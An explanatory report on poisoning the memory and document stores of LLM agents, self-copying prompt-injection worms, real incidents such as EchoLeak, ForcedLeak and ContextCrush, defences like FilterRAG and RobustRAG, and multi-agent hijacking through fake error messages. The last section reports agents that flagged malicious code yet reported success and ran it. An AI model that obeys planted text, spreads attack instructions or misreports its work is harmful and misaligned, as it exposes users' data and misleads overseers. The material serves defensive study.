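Averaged over several agents and sets of tasks, 98.2% of the attack requests produced the intended reasoning, and so did 76.8% of the victims' later requests. The agent most like the purchasing assistant shops in a simulated store with 1.18 million real products. The attack on that agent succeeded 77.4% of the time with GPT-4 and 98.9% with the newer GPT-4o. Dong and colleagues counted a success when the malicious reasoning appeared in the reply, whether or not a purchase followed.

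Attack requests also made up a large share of the memory in their tests. For the shopping agent, they mixed 15 attack requests, each in several versions, with 50 ordinary ones. Raising the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100 cut the attack's success rate against the health-records agent from 68.9% to 31.1% on one database, but barely changed it against the shopping agent. These tests are too small to predict how often the attack would succeed against a company's memory, which might hold many thousands of records.

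MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory. If each employee has a separate memory, the attacker needs access to the victim's account. Unless the company lets suppliers chat with the purchasing assistant, they can't send it requests, so this attack would have to come from an employee or someone using a stolen login.

### Three rounds of a shared store

An outsider who can't send requests can still reach the memory through what the agent reads. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, describes the process with two equations:

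c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t)  and  M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t)

At the start of session t, the retrieval step ρ uses the user's request x_t to fetch context c_t from the memory left by the previous session. At the end, the update step U combines that memory with τ_t, the full record of what the agent read and did, to produce the new memory M_t. An attacker who alters one tool result changes τ_t, and so can change M_t without accessing the memory system directly. Later sessions then read the altered memory and write to it.

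Suppose the purchasing assistant saves a short note on each finished request in the document store it searches. Halden uploads one false sheet and does nothing more.

| Round | What an employee asks | What the retriever returns about Halden | What the assistant does | What it saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Check Halden's cartridge and pay the invoice if it meets the rule | The false sheet | Pays the invoice and promises a reorder | A note that the cartridge is 80% recycled and meets the rule |
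| 2 | List the toner suppliers that meet the rule | The sheet and the note | Puts Halden first | A list of compliant suppliers, with Halden at 80% |
| 3 | Move next quarter's toner order to the best supplier on recycled content | The sheet, the note and the list | Cancels a rival's order by email and orders from Halden | A record that the company chose Halden for its recycled content |

By round 3, three documents agree, and all of them derive from Halden's sheet. Two carry the assistant's name, so an employee who would distrust a supplier's own claims may well accept them. The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded more often when more of the retrieved texts supported the false answer. The effect may be different here because nobody wrote the assistant's notes to deceive, but Halden now has three supporting texts from a single upload.

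If someone deletes the sheet after round 1, the note remains, so whoever cleans up has to find that too. In the table of who can write to each component, the document store's row should now list the assistant and everyone whose text reaches the assistant.

The loop will also spread a correction. If an employee checks the certificate after round 1 and changes the note to 30%, later rounds can retrieve the corrected figure. How far an error spreads depends largely on whether anyone checks the first note before other work builds on it.

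### Instructions that copy themselves

In the purchasing example, the agents spread Halden's claim only because they happened to need it. An attacker can instead tell the model to copy the attack into whatever it writes. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built such an attack for email assistants and called it Morris II, after the worm that spread across the internet in 1988. They describe the text as follows:

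G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

G is the model, and ‖ joins pieces of text. j is meant to make the model put the attacker's text above its other instructions, r is an instruction to copy that text into the output, and m is a malicious task. p₂ is the result of the task, such as a list of private details, and pre and suf are harmless text. Because the output contains j, r and m unchanged, it can carry the attack to the next model that reads it.

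The attacker sends one email, which the recipient's assistant adds to its document store. When the recipient later asks the assistant to draft an email, the retriever may return the attacker's email among others. The model then copies the attack into the draft, along with private information from the recipient's other mail. The next person's assistant stores the message, and the process repeats.

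Cohen and colleagues tested this in a laboratory on an application they had built, using emails from the energy company Enron. They report one newly compromised assistant for about every five emails the model generated. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees and notes that it showed the attack was feasible, not that a worm was spreading through public email. It also qualifies the term "zero-click". The recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link, but the application still has to store, retrieve and process the hostile message automatically.

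Cohen and colleagues also built a detector that flags output that is similar to the model's input, since a worm copies itself from one to the other. The detector caught every worm in their main evaluation and wrongly flagged 1.5% of legitimate cases. It would probably miss the loop in the purchasing assistant, where the agents restate a false figure in their own words.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) studied the same kind of copying inside a single multi-agent system. One agent reads a poisoned email, PDF or web page and passes the attack to the next. To steal data, the attack must compromise at least three agents: one that reads documents, one that reads a database and one that writes code to send the data out. The attack text includes a space where each agent can add what it has found.

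Tests on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the self-copying attack with a version that couldn't copy itself. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the version without copying rarely got past the second agent. When all agents saw the full history, copying mattered less. For data theft with more than three agents, copying slightly reduced success, probably because reproducing the attack made an already complicated task harder. Among failed attacks, GPT-4o had ignored the planted instructions in 66% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Once compromised, however, GPT-4o carried out the attack more accurately than GPT-3.5.

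Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns in which agents met in random pairs and remembered their conversations. Starting from one compromised agent, the attack reached all 10 agents in a small town after 4.7 turns on average and all 50 in a larger one after about 11. A model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10, and the spread depended on a line in the attack text instructing that model to give the text the top score. Without that line, GPT-4o rated the text 1.94 on average, and the infection died out after three turns because other memories outranked it.

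One defence labelled each message with the name of the agent that sent it. The label alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Combined with a second marker that separated users' text from agents' text, it stopped every attack. However, the attacks were handwritten, and an automated attacker might do better.

### What later tests found

Companies have since replaced the models in both studies. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris II attack on Falcon3, an open model from December 2024, and reports that it still worked. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) planted one malicious email per question in a real user's mailbox and tested both a single agent and a multi-agent system. It treats whether the outgoing email contains a phishing link and whether it contains the instructions to copy as separate outcomes. The attack can continue only if the email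 contains those instructions.

In the largest of these later tests, reported in *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform with more than 40,000 active instances. They ran its real code on an isolated network. Their worm gets an agent to write the attack into its own configuration file, which the software loads at the start of every session, so the attack doesn't depend on retrieval after the first infection. The worm then spreads through the chat channels that agents share.

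Across 2,250 trials with five models, the attack succeeded 63% of the time overall and 82% of the time when the infected agent recommended a malicious skill to the next one. Infections passed through as many as five further agents. They tended to weaken when models had to reproduce the attack as text, because small changes in wording built up, whereas a link to the attacker's web page stays the same at every step. OpenClaw's sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. Few if any of the public configurations the researchers surveyed had the effective controls switched on.

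*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 routes of attack on a six-agent system modelled on real deployments, and 31.2% of injections succeeded, a lower rate than in *AgentWorm*. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%. The difference between the two papers' results may be due as much to the targets as to the attacks, since OpenClaw's default settings leave almost any tool call to the model's judgement.

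### EchoLeak

Security researchers have found the first part of this chain, in which outside text leads to a harmful action, in products that companies were already using. One example is EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for office work. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how anyone able to email an employee could extract data with one crafted email, without logging in to anything. The attack bypassed several of Microsoft's protections.

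Copilot could reach the user's connected Microsoft 365 services, so their contents were at risk. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Willison, 2025) classifies EchoLeak as a familiar type of attack in which the model writes private data into a link that points to the attacker's server. These attacks combine access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". In principle, removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

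Aim Labs, the research team that found the flaw, reported it in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it by June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in the wild, so the only known attack is the researchers' demonstration.

### ForcedLeak

In the ForcedLeak case, the attacker only had to fill in a public web form. Companies use Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature to collect enquiries from potential customers, and each enquiry goes into the company's customer database. An attacker could put instructions in a large text field on the form. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that Salesforce's Agentforce agent carried out those instructions when an employee later used the agent normally.

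The agent could read email addresses, sales forecasts and old customer records. Salesforce limited which web addresses the agent could send data to, but the approved list included a domain whose registration had expired. An attacker could buy that domain to receive the data.

Noma Security found the flaw and reported it on 28 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). By 8 September, Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses. These measures stop the agent from sending data to untrusted addresses, but they don't stop it from reading hostile text in the next enquiry.

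Published accounts describe data that attackers could have taken but report no theft from a customer. This is less reassuring than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* repeats advice to search existing enquiries for unusual submissions, which any company that had the form switched on should do.

### ContextCrush

The ContextCrush flaw let attackers send instructions to coding assistants through software documentation. Context7, an MCP server from Upstash, supplies assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code with up-to-date documentation for software libraries. Anyone could register a library and fill in a "Custom Rules" field with guidance for AI assistants. BeyondMachines' *ContextCrush Flaw Exposes AI Development Tools to Attacks* reports that Context7 passed on this guidance word for word. When a programmer's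 assistant looked up a library that an attacker had registered, it received the attacker's instructions from a source the programmer had chosen to trust.

The assistant ran with the programmer's own permissions. NVD's *CVE-2026-75130 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists theft of passwords and keys from configuration files and deletion of files on the victim's machine. Noma's researchers demonstrated a compromise using a poisoned library entry. PointGuard AI says there were no confirmed reports of real attacks when the flaw became public.

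MCPProxy's *ContextCrush, DockerDash, and the Death of Trusted MCP Servers* (2026) states that Noma reported the problem on 18 February 2026, Upstash fixed it five days later, and the details were published on 5 March. It argues that other servers that pass on user-written content remain exposed to the same kind of attack.

Press reports called ContextCrush critical, but VulnCheck's *Context7 Prompt Injection via Custom AI Instructions* rates it medium, at 6.4 out of 10. A company that reviews only high and critical vulnerabilities would therefore have missed it. The detailed rating lists no damage to Context7 itself and high damage to the systems connected to it. This is normal for poisoned text, because the server that delivers it keeps working properly.

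## Protecting and testing a document store

A system with a poisoned document store still answers most questions correctly, so its owner can't rely on obvious failures to reveal the poisoning. The owner can intervene at six successive points: when someone writes a text to the store, when the system records the text's origin, when it screens the text, when the retriever selects it, when the model answers from it, and when another agent acts on the answer. Mu and colleagues found that research on RAG security concentrates on attacks. Most defences with published measurements cover only one or two of these points.

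### Fewer writers

The purchasing company could let only its own staff add documents, let suppliers upload files to a holding area until an employee releases them, or give each supplier a folder that the assistant searches immediately but treats as that supplier's own claims. Staff-only entry takes the most labour. A holding area delays every new price list until someone has read it. Separate folders cause no delay, but Halden could still lie about its own products. A holding area makes sense for certificates and anything else that can trigger a payment, while separate folders are probably good enough for brochures.

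The owner of a store built from the web can't choose who writes to it. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. A list of approved websites reduces the exposure but excludes answers that appear only on other sites. Restricting write access also does little against an insider, and an assistant that saves notes to the store also has that access.

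Staff can test the control by comparing the store with the release log every night. A text without a matching release got in some other way. Staff can also check the log for files released too quickly for anyone to have read them, such as forty by one employee in two minutes.

### A record of each text's origin

Each document needs a record of the account that uploaded it, the organisation behind that account, the date and the document it replaces, if any. The record also needs the file's hash, a short fingerprint that changes when the file changes. RAG software normally splits documents into chunks, short pieces that it stores and retrieves separately, so every chunk needs a link to this record. The assistant's notes should record the origins of the texts it used. When Halden's false sheet leads to a note and then to a list of compliant suppliers, all three documents carry Halden's name,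 and an employee can see that they repeat one supplier's claim.

A record of a document's origin shows who made a claim but not whether it is true, so Halden's false sheet would have a flawless record. The company can still base rules on these records. It might accept a recycled-content figure only from the laboratory that issued the certificate, or let only staff mark a document as outdated. The main drawback is that old files often have no known origin, so the company must either exclude them or label them as unverified. A simple way to test the links between a document and the chunks and notes made from it is to delete the document and then search for its contents. If a chunk or note still turns up, the links are broken.

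### Screening at entry

Many filters use perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n words, it is

PPL = exp( −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. Gibberish scores high and fluent prose scores low, so the filter flags texts above a threshold.

Zou and colleagues calculated the perplexity of all the genuine and PoisonedRAG texts, and found that any threshold that caught most of the PoisonedRAG texts also flagged a large share of the genuine ones. This isn't surprising, since GPT-4 had written the false passages and the black-box attack only put an ordinary question in front of them. The white-box texts, which had some words swapped, were slightly easier to detect. The exact detection curves warrant some caution because Zou and colleagues say they calculated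 perplexity with OpenAI's cl100k_base, which is a tokenizer and can't supply word probabilities.

Even a fairly accurate filter creates a lot of work in a large store. If it wrongly flagged 1% of the 2.68 million texts in the Natural Questions store, staff would have about 27,000 harmless texts to review.

Newer attackers can also optimise for fluency. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write poisoned text and rewarded it for low perplexity. Its texts had an average perplexity of 13.1, compared with 23.4 for the genuine collection, so a filter that flags unusually high perplexity would let them through.

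Zou and colleagues also tried to remove duplicates by deleting texts with identical hashes. The attack success rate didn't change on any of the three collections, because GPT-4 had worded each false passage differently.

Screening still catches cruder attacks, and it is well suited to finding hidden text. Hu and colleagues put poisoned text into the source code of a fictitious academic's homepage and hid it from visitors with ordinary page styling. A RAG system that had copied the page then answered only 2 of the 40 questions it had previously answered correctly. They present this as a way for website owners to protect their content, but a hostile supplier could use the same method. Storing only the text a human reader would see should prevent the attack, but the software then has to render each page or PDF, which takes longer than extracting the raw text.

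Staff can test the screening filter by uploading harmless files that it should block. If the filter has flagged nothing for months, it may have stopped working. It also provides no protection if staff always override its warnings.

### Limits at retrieval

The owner can stop one supplier's texts from filling the model's input by allowing each source only one or two of the five retrieved passages. This limit depends on the record of origin and fails if Halden can open several supplier accounts. It can also exclude useful material, because the most relevant documents about Halden's cartridge may all come from Halden. If the software logs each source's share of the retrieved passages, a new source that suddenly supplies most of them for one product will stand out.

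A company can also give some sources more weight than others. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen and colleagues give priority to more reliable documents and prove that the method withstands a limited amount of corruption under certain assumptions. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation when there are many documents, so they also offer a version that samples documents according to their reliability. Someone still has to decide how reliable each source is, including how far to trust what Halden says about itself.

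Retrieving more passages weakened PoisonedRAG but didn't stop it, and the longer input makes every answer more expensive.

Another simple defence is to have a language model paraphrase the employee's question before searching, so that a text written to match the original wording may no longer rank highly. When Zou and colleagues tested this, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell by at most 12 percentage points. Planted texts still ranked highly because a retriever matches meaning as well as wording, and a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. In the black-box attack, they still filled all five places on HotpotQA after rewording. On MS-MARCO, their share fell from 89% to 70%, but that is still three or four of the five passages, which is usually enough for the attack to succeed.

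Hu and colleagues also paraphrased the retrieved passages. With Llama3-8b, Confundo's success rate fell from 88% to 81% when they reworded the question, to 76% when they reworded the passages, and to 73% when they did both. An accurate paraphrase preserves any false statements in the original. Each rewording also requires another model call before the employee gets an answer. Reranking, in which a second model reorders the retrieved passages by relevance, reduced Confundo's success rate to 78%.

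### FilterRAG

A planted text has to resemble the question and also push an answer, so it may contain an unusual concentration of words from both. Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a filter called FilterRAG around this idea:

1. The retriever returns s candidate texts, more than the main model will read.
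2. For each candidate d, a smaller language model answers the question q from d alone. Call its answer a.
3. The software finds the words in d that also occur in q or a, including words of similar meaning, and calculates

   Freq-Density(d) = Σ Freq(w, d) / UniqueWords(d)

   where the sum runs over those shared words, Freq(w, d) is the number of times w occurs in d, and UniqueWords(d) is the number of different words in d.
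4. It discards every text whose density is at or above a threshold ε and gives the best k of the remaining texts to the main model.

Suppose a planted text about the toner cartridge has 40 different words, and words from the question and answer occur in it 12 times. Its density is 12/40 = 0.30, which is above the threshold ε = 0.2, so the filter removes it. A genuine specification sheet with 200 different words and 18 such occurrences has a density of 0.09, so the filter keeps it. But the filter also removes a genuine product label with 30 different words and 9 such occurrences, because its density is 0.30.

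Edemacu and colleagues varied the threshold on MS-MARCO with GPT-4 as the main model. Without a filter, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 82.4% of the questions and accuracy was 17.3%. With no planted texts, accuracy was 85.1%.

| Threshold ε | Planted share of the texts that reach the model | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 9% | 84.0% |
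| 0.3 | 23.0% | 20% | 76.4% |
| 0.4 | 54.0% | 32% | 46.2% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 54% | 28.0% |

The strictest setting blocked the most attacks but also removed so many genuine texts that more than a third of the answers were wrong or missing. The best setting depends on how long and repetitive a company's documents are, so each company has to find it by testing on its own files.

A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the hand-chosen ε with a simple classifier trained on the density and three other measurements, including perplexity. Its accuracy was usually slightly higher, but the owner needs labelled examples of poisoned text to train it, and these will probably come from known attacks.

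The paper concludes that the filters come within 0.2% of the accuracy of an unpoisoned system, but the gaps in its tables range from 0.2 to about 19 percentage points. The largest gap was on HotpotQA when the attacker had access to the retriever.

The test conditions were also artificial. Edemacu and colleagues deliberately retrieved two planted and two genuine texts and let the main model read two, so a perfect filter always had enough genuine material left. They tested the filter only against PoisonedRAG, and they didn't measure how much computation it takes to run the smaller model on every candidate. An attacker who knows the rule can write text that stays below the threshold. The filter may also be weak against Halden, whose altered sheet is an ordinary specification sheet with one wrong number. An owner who uses FilterRAG should log how many texts it discards for each question, because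 a rise after a new document template arrives probably means the filter is discarding genuine files.

### RobustRAG

When a model reads five passages together, a single bad one can influence how it interprets the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this by having the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combining the answers. They call the method RobustRAG. Its keyword version works with any language model:

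1. The software divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω neighbouring passages. With ω = 1, each passage is its own group.
2. The model answers the question once for each group and may reply "I don't know".
3. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. A word counts once per answer, however often that answer repeats it.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches μ = min(α·n, β), where n is the number of groups that gave an answer and α and β are settings.
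5. The model sees the question and the surviving keywords, without any of the passages, and writes the final answer.

For longer texts, a second version combines the answers word by word. For each group, the model gives every possible next word fragment a probability, and the software adds up each fragment's probabilities across the groups. Since no probability exceeds 1, one malicious group can add at most 1 to any total. If the two highest totals are too close, the software uses the fragment that the model would choose without any documents.

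RobustRAG's guarantee applies to one question at a time. Let k′ be the number of malicious passages among the k retrieved, r′ the system's answer under attack, a the correct answer and M a score for the quality of an answer. RobustRAG is τ-robust for the question if M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every possible set of k′ malicious passages, including those the researchers didn't test. If M is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, τ = 1 means that the answer stays correct whatever those passages contain and wherever they rank, even if the attacker knows exactly how the defence works.

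To calculate τ for the keyword version, the software sorts the words from the genuine answers into three kinds. Words with a count of at least μ always survive, and words with a count below μ − k′ never do. The attacker can decide whether the words in between survive, so the software tries every combination of them and takes the worst result as τ. It repeats this for each number of malicious answers up to k′, because that number also affects μ. If there are too many combinations to check, it sets τ to 0. The calculation needs genuine passages and a known correct answer, so a company can run it on test questions but can't use it to certify a live answer.

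### Five passages and a vote

Xiang and colleagues explain the guarantee using the simplest case, majority voting, in which each passage produces one vote. The guarantee holds only if the winner among the genuine passages leads the runner-up by more than k′ votes, because k′ malicious passages can add at most k′ votes to the runner-up.

Suppose the research agent retrieves five passages about the cartridge. The genuine ones give the true figure of 30%, the malicious ones give 80%, and each malicious passage replaces the lowest-ranked genuine one. The table shows the votes for each figure, first if every remaining genuine passage states the true figure and then if only two do and the rest produce "I don't know".

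| Malicious passages | All genuine passages answer | Guaranteed? | Only two genuine passages answer | Guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 1 | Yes | 2 to 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes | 2 to 2 | No |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | No | 2 to 3 | No |

With two malicious passages and three genuine ones that contain the answer, the genuine lead is 3, which is more than the number of malicious passages. With three malicious passages, the lead is only 2, and Halden wins the vote. The limit is therefore at most two malicious passages out of five, and in general fewer than half of k. It drops to one when only two genuine passages contain the answer. This will happen often, since Zhang and colleagues found that for most questions fewer than three of the top five passages were relevant.

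Larger groups lower the limit further. With ω = 2, five passages form three groups, and two malicious passages in different groups control two of the three votes. But larger groups also give the model more material for each answer, which matters when a question needs facts from two documents.

A distributor's catalogue that innocently copied Halden's 80% figure counts as a malicious passage in this calculation, as does a note the assistant wrote from Halden's sheet. Allowing only one passage per origin makes the vote much more useful, because Halden then gets one vote however many files it uploads.

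Xiang and colleagues mostly tested RobustRAG with one malicious passage among ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary RAG system. RobustRAG could guarantee correct answers to 38% of the questions, while the ordinary system could guarantee none. Against PoisonedRAG and planted commands, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to about 10%. They used GPT-3.5 and two small open models, but the voting limit doesn't depend on the model.

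Researchers have tested attacks and defences in very different situations. In PoisonedRAG's main experiment, planted texts filled nearly all five places for retrieved texts, so no vote among them could help. In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose a newer provable method of combining passages, and their default test has one malicious text among eight. They also point out that many defences become unreliable when the model knows little about the subject of the retrieved texts, such as a cartridge launched last month.

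RobustRAG needs a model call for every group and another for the final answer. Running the group calls in parallel limits the delay but not the cost. The votes can also serve as a useful warning. If the result is 3–2, or several replies about one supplier are "I don't know", the system should show the employee the disagreement instead of giving a confident answer.

### Checking the answer and acting on it

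A relevance check may miss a false passage. Zou and colleagues attacked Self-RAG, whose model reviews its own output, and CRAG, which assesses the quality of retrieved texts before using them. Their black-box attack still succeeded 73% to 87% of the time, because the planted texts were relevant to the question.

A fact-checker that searches the same store won't help either. Zou and colleagues also poisoned a system that decides whether retrieved texts support or refute a claim, and the system gave the attacker's verdict on 97 of 100 claims. The purchasing company needs evidence from a source Halden can't edit, such as the issuing laboratory's own register, where it can look up the certificate number. These lookups take time and work only for facts that an independent party records. If they often contradict the assistant, one of the earlier steps is failing.

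The last step is to keep retrieved text away from tools that can do damage. The research agent could return a fixed form with the figure, a yes or no, and the origins of its evidence, so that no supplier's text reaches the payment agent. Ordinary software could then block any payment for which all the evidence comes from the payee. An employee would have to handle the blocked payments, which removes some of the benefit of automation. A weekly search for completed payments backed only by the payee's evidence would show whether the rule works.

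### How splitting and rewording affect attacks

Researchers testing attacks in the laboratory often assume that the system stores a planted text whole and that the user asks exactly the question the attacker expected. Hu and colleagues tested what happens when neither assumption holds. They split documents into chunks of 128 tokens, a size they chose because it gave accurate answers, and retrieved the top three chunks.

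Splitting documents into chunks can separate the part of a planted text that gets it retrieved from the part that carries the false answer, so neither chunk does both. On questions about the Harry Potter books with Llama3-8b, the best of four earlier attacks, AuthChain, succeeded only 54% of the time. Rewording the questions reduced the earlier attacks' effectiveness by a further 40–50%.

Confundo's training imitates document splitting by cutting each draft at a random point and rewarding the generator if either piece still works. It also rewards text that works for several wordings of the question. With one planted text of about 31 words per question, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, and rewording the questions reduced its success rate by only 7%. Its success rate stayed between 86% and 92% across target models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

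PoisonedRAG's 97% success rate therefore probably overstates what an attacker would achieve with the published method against a company's real pipeline. Its experiments used five planted texts per question and collections of short passages that needed no splitting, which may also be why rewording did so little to weaken the attack. But if PoisonedRAG fails against a company's store, that shows only that the store resists an old attack, and Hu and colleagues warn that such tests can create a "false sense of security".

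The researchers built Confundo's target systems themselves, so its 88% isn't a forecast either. Splitting documents into chunks hardly affects Halden's simplest attack, because a chunk that keeps the cartridge's name next to its true recycled-content figure will also keep the name next to a false one. Companies should choose a chunk size for accuracy and not count on it for protection. Mu and colleagues explain that large chunks can distract the model from the main point, while small ones can break up the meaning.

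### A test protocol

The test should run on a copy of the store with payments and outgoing mail disconnected.

1. **Choose the target questions.** Pick questions where an outsider would profit from a wrong answer, and include facts that the model can't know from training. For each one, write down the correct answer, a false target answer and several wordings from employees who haven't seen the planted texts. There must be enough questions for the resulting rates to mean something.

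2. **Measure a clean baseline.** Run every question with no planted texts, and record both the accuracy and how often the false target answer appears anyway. In Edemacu and colleagues' tests on HotpotQA, LLaMA-3 produced the attacker's answer to 31% of questions from a clean store, compared with 8–9% for the GPT models. Without a baseline, a tester would count these as successful attacks. Run the questions with each defence on and off, too, to see how many correct answers it costs when there is no attack.

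3. **Plant texts the way an outsider would.** Upload them through the supplier page so that they pass through the real screening, splitting and indexing. Begin with an honest document in which only one figure is false, then try a published attack, and then one that the testers have adapted to this pipeline. Repeat with one, two and three texts per question, because a defence based on voting may hold at two and fail at three.

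4. **Report two rates separately.** The retrieval rate is the share of questions for which at least one planted passage reaches the model. The answer-change rate is the share of questions answered correctly in the baseline that now get the false target answer. Suppose two systems each change 9 answers out of 100. In one, planted passages reached the model for 90 questions and it resisted most of them, so a switch to a weaker model could be disastrous. In the other, they reached it for only 10, so the retriever is providing nearly all the protection, and a better-worded text might get past it. Hu and colleagues found a similar gap when they removed the part of Confundo's training that deals with realistic pipelines. The retrieval rate was still 91%, but the attack success rate with Llama3-8b fell from 88% to 59%.

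5. **Retest after every change to the pipeline.** This includes a new chunk size, embedding model, reranker, value of k, filter threshold, prompt or language model, and any new group of people who can upload files. Keep the questions the same so that the results are comparable, but adapt the strongest attack again each time, since a text written for the old pipeline may fail against the new one for reasons that have nothing to do with security.

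## How delegation lets an attacker escalate privileges

The defences around a document store look for texts that mislead a model about a fact, but an attacker can also plant a text about the task itself. Halden might upload a file that contains only a notice that it won't open in the normal way and another agent has to deal with it, with no claim about recycled plastic. If the research agent passes this notice on, the orchestrator may bring in an agent with much more authority than the research agent.

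### Data and status reports

Triedman and colleagues divide what agents send back into data and metadata. Data is the content, such as "The cartridge is 80% recycled", and metadata is the status reports and error messages sent with it, such as "I couldn't open the certificate".

A false recycling figure and an error message can both affect which agent acts next. The false figure leads to a payment only if the employee has asked for one, but the error message can bring in an agent for a purpose that nobody requested.

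Developers want this flexibility because a system that stopped at the first unreadable file would be of little use. But the orchestrator receives both data and metadata as text, and a reading agent's report often includes text copied from the file. An error message that Halden typed into a document can therefore look just like one from the company's own software.

Multi-agent frameworks differ in how they choose the next agent. In a round-robin system, the agents act in a fixed order. In other systems, a central orchestrator model reads the replies so far and picks an agent. Some orchestrators, including Magentic-One from Microsoft's AutoGen framework, also keep a written ledger of the task and its progress. In all three designs, each agent sees part of what the others have written and done.

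Triedman and colleagues describe a run of such a system as a chain of actions. In simplified form, a control-flow hijack looks like this:

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → attack trace

Each A is one agent's action. The run is normal until agent n reads the hostile document, d′. Agent n's output then redirects the system to the attacker's sequence of actions, which it follows until the run ends. A check of the user's request or the original plan would find nothing wrong, because the attack begins after both.

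### From the reader to the code runner

The simplest attack begins when a user asks what a local file contains, perhaps one saved from an email:

1. The orchestrator passes the request to a file-reading agent.
2. The agent opens the file. The text imitates an error message, which claims that the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program. Malicious code follows.
3. The agent reports the supposed error to the orchestrator.
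4. The orchestrator treats it as an obstacle and tells a code-running agent to run the file. The code opens a reverse shell, a connection that lets the attacker type commands on the user's machine.

The reading agent can't run code and only reported what it found. The code-running agent followed an instruction from its own orchestrator. Like Hardy's compiler, it used its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who had none. The attacker needed only a file that the user would ask about.

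In the web version, a page redirects the system to a file download, and the system runs the file when trying to view it.

### Tests on three frameworks

Triedman and colleagues tested these attacks in 2025 on AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks. They used four models that companies have since replaced, although CrewAI worked only with the two from OpenAI. They combined three fake error messages with two wordings of the user's request and ran each combination ten times, so each figure in the table rests on about 60 trials. The code was an undisguised reverse shell, which a model should recognise and refuse to run. These are the attack success rates for the web version:

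| Framework and orchestrator | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% |
| AutoGen, round robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% |
| CrewAI, default | 62% | 43% | – | – |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% |

The paper states averages of 45% to 64% for this attack, but these don't all match its figures for individual models. It has probably swapped AutoGen's web and local-file averages, since each set equals the means of the other set's results. AutoGen's three averages, recalculated from the table, are 67%, 70% and 77%, and MetaGPT's is 49% instead of the stated 45%. Results also vary widely between models. MetaGPT ran the attacker's code in 90% of trials with one model and 2% with another.

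The researchers also tried three older templates for indirect prompt injection, all handwritten commands, which succeeded in 0% to 1% of trials in the set-ups where they were used. The researchers conclude that control-flow hijacking exploits a different weakness. But a determined attacker would have adapted the commands too, so the comparison supports only the narrower claim that a fake error message worked far better than these three commands.

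When a user directly asked for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never completed the task, yet systems built on GPT-4o ran one in 58% to 90% of the web trials. The two Gemini models had complied with about 40% of the direct requests, so the hijack had less resistance to overcome.

Attacks had the highest average success rate under round robin, even though the attacker can't influence which agent goes next in a fixed order. The code-running agent still gets a turn and can see the fake error in the shared history. A fixed order therefore provides little protection if it includes an agent that can run code.

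The attack also worked from a screenshot of the web page, with average success rates of 27% to 36% in AutoGen, so a filter that reads only a page's text would miss it. Stealing data was harder than opening a reverse shell. In CrewAI with GPT-4o throughout, 27% of data theft attempts launched from a web page succeeded, compared with 62% of reverse shell attempts. The theft took more steps, because the system had to collect the user's details, download a script and send the details out.

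### When an agent refuses

Some attacks succeeded after one agent had refused to help or recognised the danger. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote a reverse shell itself, with a comment warning against running it, and the code-running agent ran it.

In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the code. In another run, the orchestrator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and created a harmless dummy file to test with. It then realised that the user hadn't asked for the dummy file, and ran the attacker's file.

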